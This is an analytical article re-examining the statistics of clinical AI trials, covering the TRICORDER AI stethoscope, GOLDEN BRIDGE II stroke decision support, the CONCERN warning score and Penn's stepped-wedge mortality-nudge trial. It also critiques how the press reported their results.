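The device is the Eko DUO, made by the Californian company Eko Health. It works as an ordinary stethoscope but also has a microphone and electrodes. A clinician holds it against the patient's chest for 15 seconds while it records the heart's sounds and a simple electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. A phone app sends the recording to three algorithms, each of which gives a yes-or-no result. The first checks whether the left ventricle pumps out 40% or less of its blood with each beat, a weakness that is a common cause of heart failure. The second checks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, and the third checks for heart valve disease.

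*Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence* (Bachtiger, Petri and colleagues, 2022) tested the first algorithm on 1,050 people who had come for a heart ultrasound in London. With the device in the best single position, sensitivity was 84.8% and specificity was 69.5%. Only 105 had a weak ventricle, so those rates imply about 89 true alarms and 288 false ones.

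The evidence on valve disease is more limited. Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* describes a study of 357 older patients in which an AI stethoscope had a sensitivity of 92.3%, against 46.2% for a traditional one. Only 13 patients had audible valve disease, of which the AI stethoscope detected 12 cases and the traditional one 6. Trained study coordinators, not GPs, used the AI device, and several of the researchers were current or former employees of its manufacturer.

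### Two results from one trial

Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 96 practices to receive AI stethoscopes and 109 to continue as usual. Together the practices had about 1.55 million registered patients. Over 12 months, 972 people used the stethoscopes for 12,725 examinations. In the protocol, published under the same main title, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) planned to put a stethoscope in every consulting room and give each practice one training session. Clinicians chose which patients to examine with the device.

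The main outcome was the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in routine health service records. It covered everyone on a practice's list, which removes the main objection to cluster assignment. The researchers also looked at where the diagnosis was made, because 70–80% of new cases are diagnosed only after an emergency admission. Most of these patients have already seen a GP.

The table gives rate ratios with their 95% confidence intervals. Each rate ratio is the rate of new diagnoses with the device divided by the rate without it.

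| Condition | All registered patients, by the arm of their practice | Examined patients against matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.94 (0.86 to 1.02) | 2.33 (1.28 to 4.26) |
| Atrial fibrillation | no significant difference | 3.45 (2.24 to 5.32) |
| Valve disease | no significant difference | 1.92 (1.09 to 3.40) |

The middle column shows the intention-to-treat analysis, which also found no difference in where doctors diagnosed heart failure. The right-hand column shows an as-used comparison, which the researchers call a per-protocol analysis.

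The null result for heart failure is much more precise than the one from Nairobi. According to the protocol, the researchers designed the trial to detect a 22% rise in diagnoses (though the two rates they give are 27% apart), and the upper end of the interval is a 2% rise. Medcalf gives raw counts of 1,342 new cases with the device and 1,984 without in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, a news item from Imperial College London. Per registered patient, that is a ratio of 0.82. The published ratio of 0.94 presumably allows for differences between practices, and neither figure points to extra diagnoses.

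The outcome measure put the device at a disadvantage because it included every type of heart failure, while the algorithm is designed to detect a weak ventricle, which only about half of patients with heart failure have. The researchers counted every type because GPs' records seldom specify which type a patient has.

### Who the controls were

Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, explains the as-used comparison in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026). The researchers could link only about half of the examined patients to the data they needed. They compared these patients with an equal number of apparently similar patients from control practices, who had had at least one face-to-face consultation but had not necessarily been examined with any kind of stethoscope.

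Pillay says in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* that the researchers matched the controls by propensity score. This method uses recorded facts, such as age and existing illnesses, to estimate how likely each patient was to have the examination, then pairs patients with similar estimates. It can correct for the examined patients being older and more often having high blood pressure, but not for anything missing from the record, such as a GP's suspicion of a heart problem.

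GPs don't pick patients for a heart examination at random. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope detects three heart conditions in 15 seconds* (2025) describes the examined patients as people with breathlessness, fatigue or swollen legs or feet. A control patient of the same age and medical history might have seen the GP about an unrelated problem, such as a sore knee.

Suppose the device has no effect on diagnosis, but 4 in 10 examined patients are breathless, compared with 1 in 10 controls. If 5% of breathless patients and 0.5% of the others are diagnosed with heart failure over the next year, the rate is 2.3% among the examined patients and 0.95% among the controls. The difference in breathlessness alone would then produce a ratio of 2.4, about what the trial reported.

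The device may still account for some of the real difference. Atrial fibrillation, the condition with the largest ratio, shows up on an ECG, so a GP who records one during a routine examination should catch cases that another GP misses. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* also reports randomized evidence that a related algorithm, which reads ordinary ECGs, raised diagnoses of a weak heart from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients. That is an increase of about a third, much less than a doubling.

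### What a doubling would do to a whole practice

The two results can be checked against each other. Let f be the share of heart failure diagnoses that would have occurred among the examined patients even without the device. If the device multiplies these by 2.33 and leaves the rest alone, the ratio for the whole practice is

(1 − f) + 2.33f = 1 + 1.33f

The intention-to-treat interval ends at 1.02. For the ratio to be no higher than that, f can be at most 0.02/1.33, or about 1.5%.

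The 12,725 examinations covered at most 1.8% of the patients registered at practices with the device. If the examined patients had only the average risk of heart failure, f would be about 1.8%, which is already slightly too high. Their risk must have been higher than average, because the average registered patient was about 44 years old and most registered patients had no reason to see a doctor about their heart. If their risk was three times the average, f would be 5.4% and diagnoses across the practice would have risen by 7%, well outside the interval.

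This check is rough because an examination in month six can't affect a diagnosis made in month two. The share of diagnoses that the device could have influenced is therefore smaller than the share of patients examined. If examinations came halfway through the year on average, f could stay at 1.5% even if examined patients had about 1.7 times the average risk. That risk still seems low for people whom GPs had chosen for a heart examination.

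So the device probably didn't multiply diagnoses by 2.33. A smaller effect would fit both results. If the multiplier were 1.28, the bottom of the as-used interval, f could be as high as 7%.

By the same formula, the trial had little chance of finding a benefit across whole practices. Even with a true multiplier of 2.33, a 22% rise would have required GPs to use the device on the patients who accounted for about 17% of all heart failure diagnoses (f = 0.17).

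### How use fell over the year

Pillay reports that nearly 40% of the practices had stopped using the device by month 12. Digital Health reports 70%, but this includes practices that still used it occasionally. Use was also very uneven. According to Pillay, five practices made 34% of all recordings, and one of them made nearly a fifth.

The main obstacle to using the device was extra work. It didn't connect to the electronic health record, so clinicians had to type in the results themselves, and they sometimes struggled to get a clean signal. When the researchers asked what would most increase use, clinicians ranked integration with the record above financial incentives.

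Low use can't be the whole explanation for the null result, though, or at least it should have been expected. The protocol assumed at least 60 examinations per practice per year, and practices averaged about 133, or about 92 without the five busiest. The plan was to raise heart failure diagnoses from about 17 to 22 per practice. With 60 examinations, that would have required one extra diagnosis for every 12 patients examined, which was very optimistic for a device that clinicians could use on any patient.

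### Using assignment to estimate the effect on users

A hospital or health service may want to know what a tool does for the people it reaches, but an intention-to-treat result also averages over the people it doesn't reach. We can estimate the effect on those it reaches without comparing users with non-users. The example below uses invented numbers for a trial with 1,000 patients in each arm, where only the tool arm has access to the tool.

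| | Patients | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool arm, examined with the tool | 200 | 30 (15%) |
| Tool arm, not examined with it | 800 | 30 (3.75%) |
| Control arm | 1,000 | 50 (5%) |

The tool raised diagnoses by half, from 20 to 30, among the patients clinicians examined with it. An as-used comparison would give a threefold increase. It would compare the 15% diagnosis rate among examined patients with the 5% rate in the whole control arm. But because the arms were randomized, the control arm should also contain about 200 patients whom clinicians would have examined if they had had the tool, though nobody can identify them. The other 800 should have had about 30 diagnoses, like the 800 unexamined patients in the tool arm, which leaves 20 of the control arm's 50 diagnoses for those 200.

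Statisticians call these 200 patients compliers because they get the tool if their arm offers it and not otherwise. The effect among compliers is the difference in outcomes between the arms divided by the difference in use. Here that is (6% − 5%) / 20% = 5%, or 5 extra diagnoses per 100 patients examined.

The calculation requires that assignment is random and changes how many people use the tool. It also requires that no patient would get the tool only if assigned to the control arm, which is a safe assumption when control practices don't have it. Finally, what happens in one arm must not affect patients in the other.

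The hardest assumption to defend is that assignment affects the outcome only through use of the device. In TRICORDER, practices with the device also received training and a guideline on heart disease, which may have made GPs more alert to heart failure in patients they never examined with it. The researchers counted all types of heart failure partly because they anticipated that taking part might change how clinicians behaved.

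The method gives a discouraging result for TRICORDER. Control practices recorded about 2.3 new heart failure diagnoses per 1,000 registered patients. A rate ratio of 0.94 means about 0.14 fewer per 1,000 in the intervention practices. Dividing that by the 1.8% of patients examined gives roughly 8 fewer diagnoses per 1,000 examinations. The interval runs from about 18 fewer to 3 more, and its favourable end is equivalent to one extra diagnosis for nearly 400 examinations.

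Using the tool could reduce diagnoses if a false all-clear persuaded a GP to stop looking, but chance is a likelier explanation. The estimate is also sensitive to other small effects because so few patients had the examination. If the training alone had changed diagnoses across a practice by just 1%, the estimate would shift by more than one diagnosis per 1,000 examinations. Even a precise estimate would apply only to the kind of patients these GPs chose to examine.

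### Headlines before and after the main result

The first reports came from a cardiology conference in Madrid in the late summer of 2025, where the researchers presented the as-used figures. The practices had more than 1.5 million registered patients in total, but Galvin (2025), in *AI stethoscope can detect heart conditions in just 15 seconds* for Euronews, described them all as having symptoms of heart failure. Diagnostics World's *AI-Stethoscope Increases Cardiac Condition Diagnoses in Routine Care* (2025) presented the 2.3-fold figure as the result of a randomized evaluation, and Eko Health called the trial a "Historic Leap" in a press release. None of these reports mentioned that diagnoses hadn't risen in the practices that received the device.

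The Lancet published the full paper in January 2026 and put the intention-to-treat result first. Lumley credits the researchers and the journal for that order, but points out on StatsChat that the trial had ended before the conference and only the analysis had changed. He criticizes the Lancet for announcing the paper under a headline about the device's "promise". He thinks the as-used difference could be a real benefit but is no longer randomized evidence.

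Much of the coverage changed little. Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries*, from the research centre that supported the trial, reports the null result beneath that headline. Eko Health's *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026) omits it. The company's release quotes the trial's senior author, Nicholas Peters, as saying that the findings affirm AI can "improve population-level outcomes", which the intention-to-treat analysis did not show. NDTV's *AI-Enabled Stethoscopes May Boost Diagnosis Of Heart Diseases* reported that introducing the technology to doctors led to more frequent detection. That finding came from the as-used analysis. The trial tested the introduction of the device by random assignment and found no increase.

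The investigators say that the device performed well but too few GPs used it consistently. Patrik Bächtiger, one of the two lead authors, told Digital Health (*AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet*, 2026) that such tools help to detect heart conditions earlier, "but only if they are used and properly integrated". The investigators are right that the device reached too few patients to change much across a practice. Their claim that it worked when GPs used it rests largely on the as-used comparison, and the evidence on its accuracy during the trial is mixed.

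Blood tests or scans showed that about two-thirds of the people the device flagged for heart failure didn't have it. That isn't bad for a screening tool, but it means extra tests and worry for many patients. Florian Klinglmueller, a reader of Lumley's post, got a sensitivity of only 20% to 40% and a specificity above 90% from the full paper, but couldn't find how the researchers had established who really had each condition. If they counted all heart failure, that would partly explain the low sensitivity, because an algorithm that detects 85% of the half with a weak ventricle detects only about 42% of the total. But a GP still could not safely rule out heart failure from a negative result.

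By September 2025, before the intention-to-treat result was public, there were plans to extend use of the device to practices in Wales, South London and Sussex. Eko Health says the trial's findings informed that expansion.

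## Hospital trials that found fewer vascular events or deaths

The Kenyan trial did not settle whether AI Consult prevents treatment failure, and TRICORDER found no increase in diagnoses in practices with the stethoscope. Two larger hospital trials reported clearly better patient outcomes. In GOLDEN BRIDGE II, stroke patients at Chinese hospitals with an AI tool had about a quarter fewer new strokes, heart attacks and other vascular events. In CONCERN, patients on American wards with an AI warning system were about a third less likely to die in hospital.

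### A tool that reads brain scans and recommends treatment

An ischaemic stroke occurs when a blockage cuts off blood to part of the brain. Survivors have a higher risk of another stroke, and the best drugs for preventing it depend partly on what caused the first. The GOLDEN BRIDGE II tool finds the damaged area on an MRI scan, classifies the likely cause and recommends treatments from clinical guidelines.

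*Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports a cluster randomized trial in which 38 hospitals had the decision support system and 39 gave usual care. Between January 2021 and June 2023, the hospitals enrolled 21,603 patients within a week of their first symptoms. Before enrolment, neurologists at the hospitals with the system used it intensively for two weeks, according to NeurologyLive (2024).

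The primary outcome was a new stroke (from a blockage or a bleed), a heart attack or a death from vascular disease within three months. This happened to 320 of 11,054 patients in the tool arm (2.9%) and 416 of 10,549 in the control arm (3.9%), a difference of about one patient in 95. The adjusted hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occur in the two arms, was 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). By 12 months the figures were 4.0% and 5.5%, with a hazard ratio of 0.73 (0.56 to 0.95).

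These intervals seem to account for the similarity between patients at the same hospital. Treating all patients as independent would give an interval of about 0.64 to 0.85 at three months. The published interval is wider, consistent with a design effect of about 2.7. A second analysis, which compared hospitals instead of patients, also found a difference of about one percentage point (P = 0.003).

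Disability and deaths from any cause did not differ significantly. An earlier conference report was more favourable. NeuroNews' *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality* (2025) reported death rates at 12 months of 3.0% with the tool and 3.5% without it (P < 0.001). The conference P value for vascular events at three months was also below 0.001, compared with 0.01 in the final paper, although the event rates were the same. An analysis that ignored clustering would produce lower P values from the same event rates.

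Disability may even have been more common with the tool. NeurologyLive reports that 11.8% and 9.6% of patients were dead or at least moderately disabled at three months, with an odds ratio of 1.24 (0.97 to 1.59). It doesn't label the two percentages, but the first is probably the tool group's, because the article lists that group first elsewhere and the odds ratio fits that order. Preventing one vascular event per 95 patients could lower disability by about one percentage point at most, and a trial might easily miss a change that small. Still, the favourable end of the odds ratio's interval allows a fall of only about a quarter of a point.

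### Whether better care can explain fewer events

The trial's main process outcome was a score covering 13 recommended steps in stroke care, eight early in the hospital stay and five at discharge, according to NeuroNews' *AI-based decision support system helps improve post-stroke vascular outcomes at three months*. The score is the number of steps carried out divided by the number for which patients were eligible. The trial's registry entry on trials.co lists anti-clotting drugs within 48 hours, intensive statin treatment and drugs for high blood pressure among the treatments tracked.

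| | Tool arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 11,054 | 10,549 |
| Steps due | 84,276 (7.62 per patient) | 78,834 (7.47 per patient) |
| Steps carried out | 77,049 (6.97 per patient) | 70,794 (6.71 per patient) |
| Care score | 91.4% | 89.8% |
| New vascular events within three months | 320 (2.9%) | 416 (3.9%) |

A rise of 1.6 percentage points seems small next to a 26% fall in events. To compare them, we can estimate how large a fall the extra steps should produce:

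expected relative reduction = k × r × e

Here k is the number of extra steps per patient, r is the risk of the patients who receive them, relative to the average patient's risk, and e is the share of that risk that one step removes. The formula assumes that the effects are small enough to be added together.

Each patient was due about 7.6 steps, so a rise of 1.6 percentage points means k = 0.12, or one extra step for every eight patients. If these patients had average risk (r = 1) and each extra step cut that risk by a third, which would be a good result for a single drug, events would fall by 4% and the hazard ratio would be 0.96.

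For a 26% reduction, r × e would have to be about 2.1. Even if every extra step had eliminated the risk of a vascular event, the patients who received one would have to have started with about twice the average risk. If each step had removed a third of the risk, they would have to have started with more than six times the average.

It is hard to tell who these patients could be. *Infarct volume versus NIHSS score for ischemic and bleeding risk stratification* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the trial's data to study which patients have another stroke. At least half of the patients had mild strokes. A one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the damaged area's size raised the risk of another ischaemic stroke by only 37%.

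But the score may understate how much care changed. In the table, patients in the tool arm were also due slightly more steps, and received 0.26 more on average. The tool could have caused this, because some treatments become due only once a doctor has identified the type or cause of the stroke. If so, k is 0.26 and the expected reduction is 9%. If the tool hospitals had patients who needed more treatment to begin with, the additional steps wouldn't give the tool arm an advantage.

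The improvement may also have come in the steps that reduce risk most. News Minimalist's *AI decision support reduces stroke patients' subsequent vascular events* (2024), a summary of a conference report, mentions more prescriptions of statins, anticoagulants and pairs of drugs that keep platelets from clotting. If a step halved a patient's risk, the expected reduction would be 13%.

So the care score can plausibly explain a 4% to 13% reduction, compared with the reported 26%. The trial's interval runs from a 7% to a 42% reduction, so the two results are compatible if the true reduction is near the low end of that range.

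The care score is less certain than the paper suggests. Zhang and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.21 for carrying out a step, with an interval from 1.17 to 1.26. The interval is almost the same, 1.17 to 1.25, if all 163,110 steps are treated as independent, so they probably didn't adjust for clustering by hospital. Each hospital contributed about 2,100 steps. With an intraclass correlation of 0.05, well below the 0.156 that Tishkovskaya and colleagues reported for prompt swallowing tests, the design effect would exceed 100 and the interval would run from about 0.86 to 1.71. The hospitals with the tool may have given slightly better care from the start.

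### What else could have lowered the count

Some of the benefit could come from care that the score doesn't measure. The score records whether a patient left hospital with a statin, but not whether a doctor explained why the patient should keep taking it. Doctors who had just trained on a new stroke system may also have paid more attention to stroke patients in general. Any benefit from that extra attention would be an effect of the programme, but might have little to do with the AI.

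A third arm with training and no AI would separate the effect of the training from that of the AI. *Effect of a Multifaceted Quality Improvement Intervention on Hospital Personnel Adherence*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, describes an earlier trial in which some of the same researchers tested such a programme. According to 2 Minute Medicine, the trial's 40 hospitals enrolled 2,400 patients per arm, and the programme consisted of written protocols, a full-time quality coordinator and regular feedback on performance.

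Differences between hospitals at the start are a weaker explanation, since a difference this large would arise by chance only 0.3% of the time in the comparison of hospitals. Recruitment could still have been biased, because staff knew their hospital's arm while they were enrolling patients. Hospitals with the tool enrolled about 291 patients each, against 270 in the control arm. But even if the extra 20 or so patients per hospital had all been too healthy to have an event, the event rate among the rest would have been 3.1%, still well below the control arm's 3.9%. Healthier patients should also have had less disability, but disability was, if anything, greater in the hospitals with the tool.

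It is harder to dismiss the possibility that the tool changed how staff recorded events. In the first days after a stroke, doctors can't always tell a second stroke from the worsening of the first. A doctor with a detailed AI reading of the first scan might attribute a later finding to the original stroke, when a doctor without that reading would record a new one. Staff who believe that the tool protects their patients may also order fewer repeat scans and so find fewer new strokes. A panel that doesn't know which patients were in which arm can correct misjudged events, but it can't identify events that nobody reported.

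Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in bleeding between the arms, which is reassuring because anti-clotting drugs can cause it. But Chen and colleagues note that the trial didn't systematically look for bleeding into the damaged area of the brain, so this kind of bleed could have gone unnoticed.

Between months 3 and 12, another 120 patients in the tool arm (1.1%) and 160 in the control arm (1.5%) had their first new event, about the same relative difference as before. Better prescriptions at discharge could have lasting effects, but hospitals could also differ in how they follow up their patients over time, and the timing of events doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Zixiao Li, who led the study, named outpatient care as a possible influence on the results.

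Researchers could narrow down the explanations with data from the same hospitals. If the tool arm also recorded a quarter fewer broken hips, which the advice can't prevent, differences in the patients or the record-keeping would probably be the cause. Event rates from the year before the trial would show whether the hospitals already differed. Researchers could also check whether events fell most among the patients whose treatment the tool was most likely to change. On the current evidence, the tool or the programme around it probably prevented some vascular events, but fewer than the 26% reduction suggests.

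### A warning score built from nurses' record-keeping

CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses) uses patterns such as the frequency and timing of nurses' assessments to give the whole care team a risk score every hour, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. Most hospital warning systems depend on vital signs and laboratory results, which may change late. A worried nurse may check on a patient more often, and write more comments, before those results change. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* explains that colleagues rarely look at these comments, even though a nurse's concern is a valid reason to intervene.

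Sarah Rossetti of Columbia and colleagues tested CONCERN in a year-long cluster randomized trial of 74 hospital units in two health systems, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in hospital with the system and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 admissions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports 60,893 hospital stays, about half in each arm, and reductions of 35.6% in the risk of death, 11.2% in length of stay and 7.5% in the risk of sepsis. The raw death rates imply a 42% reduction, so the 35.6% figure presumably adjusts for differences between patients. Stays were more than half a day shorter on average, according to the American Medical Informatics Association.

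Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed them among the outcomes the system was meant to reduce, along with deaths, cardiac arrests and readmissions. But the system may save lives through these transfers, if doctors move patients to intensive care who would otherwise have died on the ward. More transfers also require more beds and staff. Liu, in a commentary for clinicians, advises hospitals to expand intensive care before they adopt such a system.

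Shorter stays could lower the hospital death rate without preventing any deaths, because a patient who dies at home the day after discharge isn't counted. If the risk of dying were the same on every day of a stay, an 11.2% shorter stay would lower the death rate from 0.95% to about 0.84%, roughly a quarter of the observed fall. Counting deaths within 30 days of admission, wherever they happen, would avoid the problem.

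Chance differences between wards might also explain the result, since a cancer ward has many more deaths than a maternity ward. If the arms were equal in size, the reported rates correspond to about 170 and 290 deaths. With about 820 admissions per ward, the difference would stay statistically significant up to a design effect of about 8, or an intraclass correlation of 0.009. A correlation that high would require death rates to vary between wards with a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points, around an average of 0.75%. This could happen in a mixture of very different wards but is unlikely among similar ones. Contamination, such as from doctors who worked on wards in both arms, could only have made the effect look smaller.

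The size of the effect is still surprising. Some patients die in hospital after choosing comfort care over further treatment, and a warning wouldn't prevent those deaths. If they made up a third of the total, the system would have had to prevent more than half of the remaining deaths to lower the total by 35.6%. The small fall in sepsis suggests that most of this benefit would have to come from preventing deaths from other causes, or from better treatment of patients who already had sepsis.

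### What the two systems have in common

Both tools work from data that hospitals already collect, so nobody has to fetch a device as the British GPs did. CONCERN works within the electronic record, and GOLDEN BRIDGE II lists automatic collection of data from that record as one of its main challenges. This probably helps, but each trial compared a whole package with usual care, so neither can show how much of its effect depended on using existing data.

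The stroke tool recommends a treatment that a doctor can prescribe immediately, while CONCERN gives a score and the team decides whether to examine the patient, call a specialist or arrange a transfer. If both results are right, a tool can change outcomes without recommending a treatment, at least where staff know how to respond when a patient is getting worse.

Both trials also measured serious outcomes in enough patients to find a difference. GOLDEN BRIDGE II recorded 736 vascular events in three months and CONCERN recorded about 460 deaths, while the Kenyan trial recorded 196 treatment failures. With fewer events, the Kenyan trial was less able to detect an effect, so the difference in results doesn't show that the hospital tools are better.

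Comparing successful trials with unsuccessful ones is a poor way to find which features matter, because the trials also differ in their patients, staff and outcomes. Trials that report unusually large effects are also more likely to have overestimated them. A hospital group could test the features directly by randomly assigning wards to four versions of one warning system. The score would appear in the patient's record or in a separate program, with or without a specific next step. Half of the wards would have each feature, so every ward would contribute to both comparisons. The researchers could measure how long a doctor takes to reach a patient after a high score, which would require far fewer admissions than comparing deaths.

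## Predictions of death that prompt cancer doctors to talk with patients: a stepped-wedge trial

GOLDEN BRIDGE II and CONCERN compared hospitals or wards that had a tool with others without it during the same months. In a University of Pennsylvania trial, every cancer clinic started without the tool and switched to it at a randomly chosen time. The tool estimated which patients were likely to die within six months and prompted clinicians to talk with those patients about their goals for treatment. Clinicians recorded these conversations with high-risk patients about four times as often after the switch, but other changes during the trial may explain some of the increase.

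### From a risk score to a text message

A serious illness conversation is a structured discussion of how patients see their prognosis and what matters most to them in treatment. Most people with cancer die without a record of one, partly because doctors are too optimistic about survival. Manz, Chivers and colleagues write in *Prospective validation of a machine learning algorithm to predict short-term mortality* that oncologists correctly identify only 35% of the patients who will die within six months.

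Parikh, Manz and colleagues (2019) developed Penn's model in *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer*. The model uses 559 items from the electronic record and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. In a silent test on current patients in spring 2019, its area under the curve was 0.89. This means that if we randomly pick one patient who died within 180 days and one who survived, the model would have given the higher risk to the patient who died 89% of the time.

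A model that ranks patients well by risk can still miss most deaths when a threshold determines who is flagged. According to Physician's Weekly, 4.2% of the 24,582 patients in the published test died within 180 days. The model gave 2.5% of patients a risk above 40%, and 45.2% of those died. That comes to about 280 of 1,030 deaths, a sensitivity of 27%. In an editorial, John Kang and colleagues criticized the low sensitivity and noted that about half of the flagged patients survived. They thought such a model was better suited to prompting conversations than to more drastic steps.

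For the trial, the researchers lowered the threshold to 10%. By the end of follow-up, 35% of high-risk patients had died, compared with 3.4% of the others, and high-risk patients accounted for 56% of all deaths.

In the trial reported in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020), clinicians received an email every Thursday with the number of conversations they had recorded in the past four weeks and a comparison with their peers. The email linked to a list of up to six high-risk patients with appointments the following week. On the morning of each appointment, the clinician got a text message suggesting a conversation, unless the clinician had opted out or had held one with that patient in the past two months.

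Clinicians in the control periods had all trained in holding these conversations, and for about a year they had received weekly emails comparing their numbers with those of their peers. The trial therefore compared one set of messages with another. The model also ran during the control periods without showing clinicians its predictions, so the researchers could identify high-risk patients in the same way before and after the switch.

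### Eight clinic groups and four steps

The trial covered 78 clinicians in nine clinics, most of which treat particular types of cancer. The researchers merged the two smallest clinics to make eight groups, then ran the trial in five four-week periods from June to November 2019. No group had the tool in the first period, and two more groups, chosen at random, got it at the start of each later period. The gastrointestinal and lymphoma clinics must have got it first, because about 80% of their visits came after the switch. The genitourinary and myeloma clinics must have got it last, because only about 20% of theirs did.

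Over the five periods, clinicians recorded a conversation in 3.6% of encounters with high-risk patients before the switch and in 15.2% after it. Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) followed the clinics to week 40 in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* and reported 3.4% (59 of 1,754) before the switch and 13.5% (510 of 3,765) after it. The control periods were the same in both papers, but the earlier paper counts 2,125 high-risk encounters in them, not 1,754, so the definition or the data must have changed slightly.

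As in the Kenyan studies, the outcome comes from clinicians' notes. A conversation counted if the clinician filled in a particular template, and the weekly emails gave clinicians a reason to use it. They probably weren't just moving notes from another format to the template, because other notes about care planning didn't become rarer. Among high-risk patients, these appeared in 2.2% of encounters before the intervention and 2.3% after it began. But clinicians may have started recording conversations they used to have without writing a planning note.

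### The standard model, term by term

Analysts of stepped-wedge trials usually start from a model that Hussey and Hughes published in 2007. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021) write it in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* as

Y_ijk = μ + α_i + β_j + δX_ij + ε_ijk

Y_ijk is the outcome for patient k of clinic i in period j, and μ is the average outcome in the first period, without the tool. The group effect α_i is how far clinic i usually lies above or below that average, and the period effect β_j is how far the outcome in all clinics has moved by period j. X_ij is 1 if the clinic has the tool in that period and 0 if it doesn't, so δ is the effect of the tool. The error ε_ijk covers whatever makes patients in the same clinic and period differ.

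Hussey and Hughes treat the group effects as random draws from a normal distribution. The variance of these effects, τ², is the between-group variance in the intraclass correlation, and the variance of the errors, σ², is the within-group variance. For a yes-or-no outcome, analysts usually put the same terms into a model of the odds.

The period effects matter most. Suppose four clinics start using the tool one by one over five periods, and the percentage of patients who have a conversation rises by 2 points each period even though the tool has no effect. Bold figures show periods with the tool.

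| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | 10 | **12** | **14** | **16** | **18** |
| Clinic 2 | 10 | 12 | **14** | **16** | **18** |
| Clinic 3 | 10 | 12 | 14 | **16** | **18** |
| Clinic 4 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | **18** |

The ten cells without the tool average 12 and the ten with it average 16, so a pooled comparison shows a 4-point gain even though the tool has no effect. The gain appears because most of the bold cells come late.

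Within each column, clinics with and without the tool have the same result. The model fits the table exactly with period effects of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, so its estimate of δ is 0. If the tool added 3 points, every bold figure would be 3 higher. The pooled comparison would then show a gain of 7, while the model would correctly estimate 3.

Group effects are necessary because clinics differ to begin with. If clinic 1 always had results 5 points above the rest, comparing clinics only within period 2 would wrongly attribute those 5 points to the tool. The model also compares each clinic with its own earlier results. Clinic 1 would improve by 2 points from period 1 to period 2, the same as the clinics that hadn't switched.

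Adjusting for time can turn a stepped-wedge trial's apparent benefit into an apparent harm. Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes (2017), in *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples*, reanalysed a British trial that trained ten teams of midwives to offer more women a procedure that can avert the need to induce labour. Adjusting for time changed the odds ratio from 1.11, which favoured the training, to 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.12). Only 17 of the 32 published stepped-wedge trials they reviewed clearly made this adjustment.

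### What adjustment does to the Penn result

The raw counts to week 40 give an odds ratio of 4.5 for a conversation with a high-risk patient. After adjusting for clinic group and period, Manz and colleagues report 2.62 (1.84 to 3.72), which would raise the rate from 3.4% to about 8%. The tool still had a clear effect, but the headline rise from 3.4% to 13.5% makes it look about twice as large.

In the first paper, all four adjusted differences that Manz and colleagues report match the raw ones to the first decimal. For high-risk patients, for example, the adjusted increase is 11.6 percentage points, and the raw rates are 15.2% and 3.6%. This is probably because they averaged their statistical model's predictions separately over encounters with and without the tool. A logistic model of the kind they used returns the raw rates when averaged this way, whatever else it adjusts for. The match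 therefore doesn't show that adjustment makes no difference, and the odds ratios in the second paper are a better guide.

The published intervals for these odds ratios may be too narrow, because the researchers randomized eight clinic groups but calculated the uncertainty as if the 42 oncologists were independent. If something affected a whole clinic for a few weeks, such as a new head who cared about these conversations, all of its oncologists would change together.

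### Effects that grow or fade

The standard model has a single δ, so it assumes a constant effect. Kenny and colleagues worked out what it estimates when the effect instead grows or fades after the switch. For four steps and five periods, the estimate is

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + w₃δ₃ + w₄δ₄

where δ₁ is the effect in a clinic's first period with the tool, δ₂ the effect in its second, and so on. One might expect each weight to be a quarter. In fact the weights depend on φ = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n), where n is the number of patients per clinic and period. At φ = 0 they are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. As φ approaches 1, they approach 1.0, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. Large clinics push φ up even when patients hardly resemble each other. With an intraclass correlation of 0.05 and 50 patients per cell, it is already 0.72.

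The table shows what the model would report at φ = 1 for four invented effects, in percentage points.

| Effect in periods 1, 2, 3 and 4 after the switch | True average | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant: 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Growing: 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Delayed: 0, 0, 4, 4 | 2 | −1.2 |
| Fading: 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

A tool that helps after a delay can thus appear harmful. The negative weights arise because the model compares clinics that switch late with those that switched early. When clinic 4 gets the tool in period 5, every other clinic already has it. If clinic 1 is still improving because its staff are learning, the model includes that improvement in the time trend and subtracts it from clinic 4's gain.

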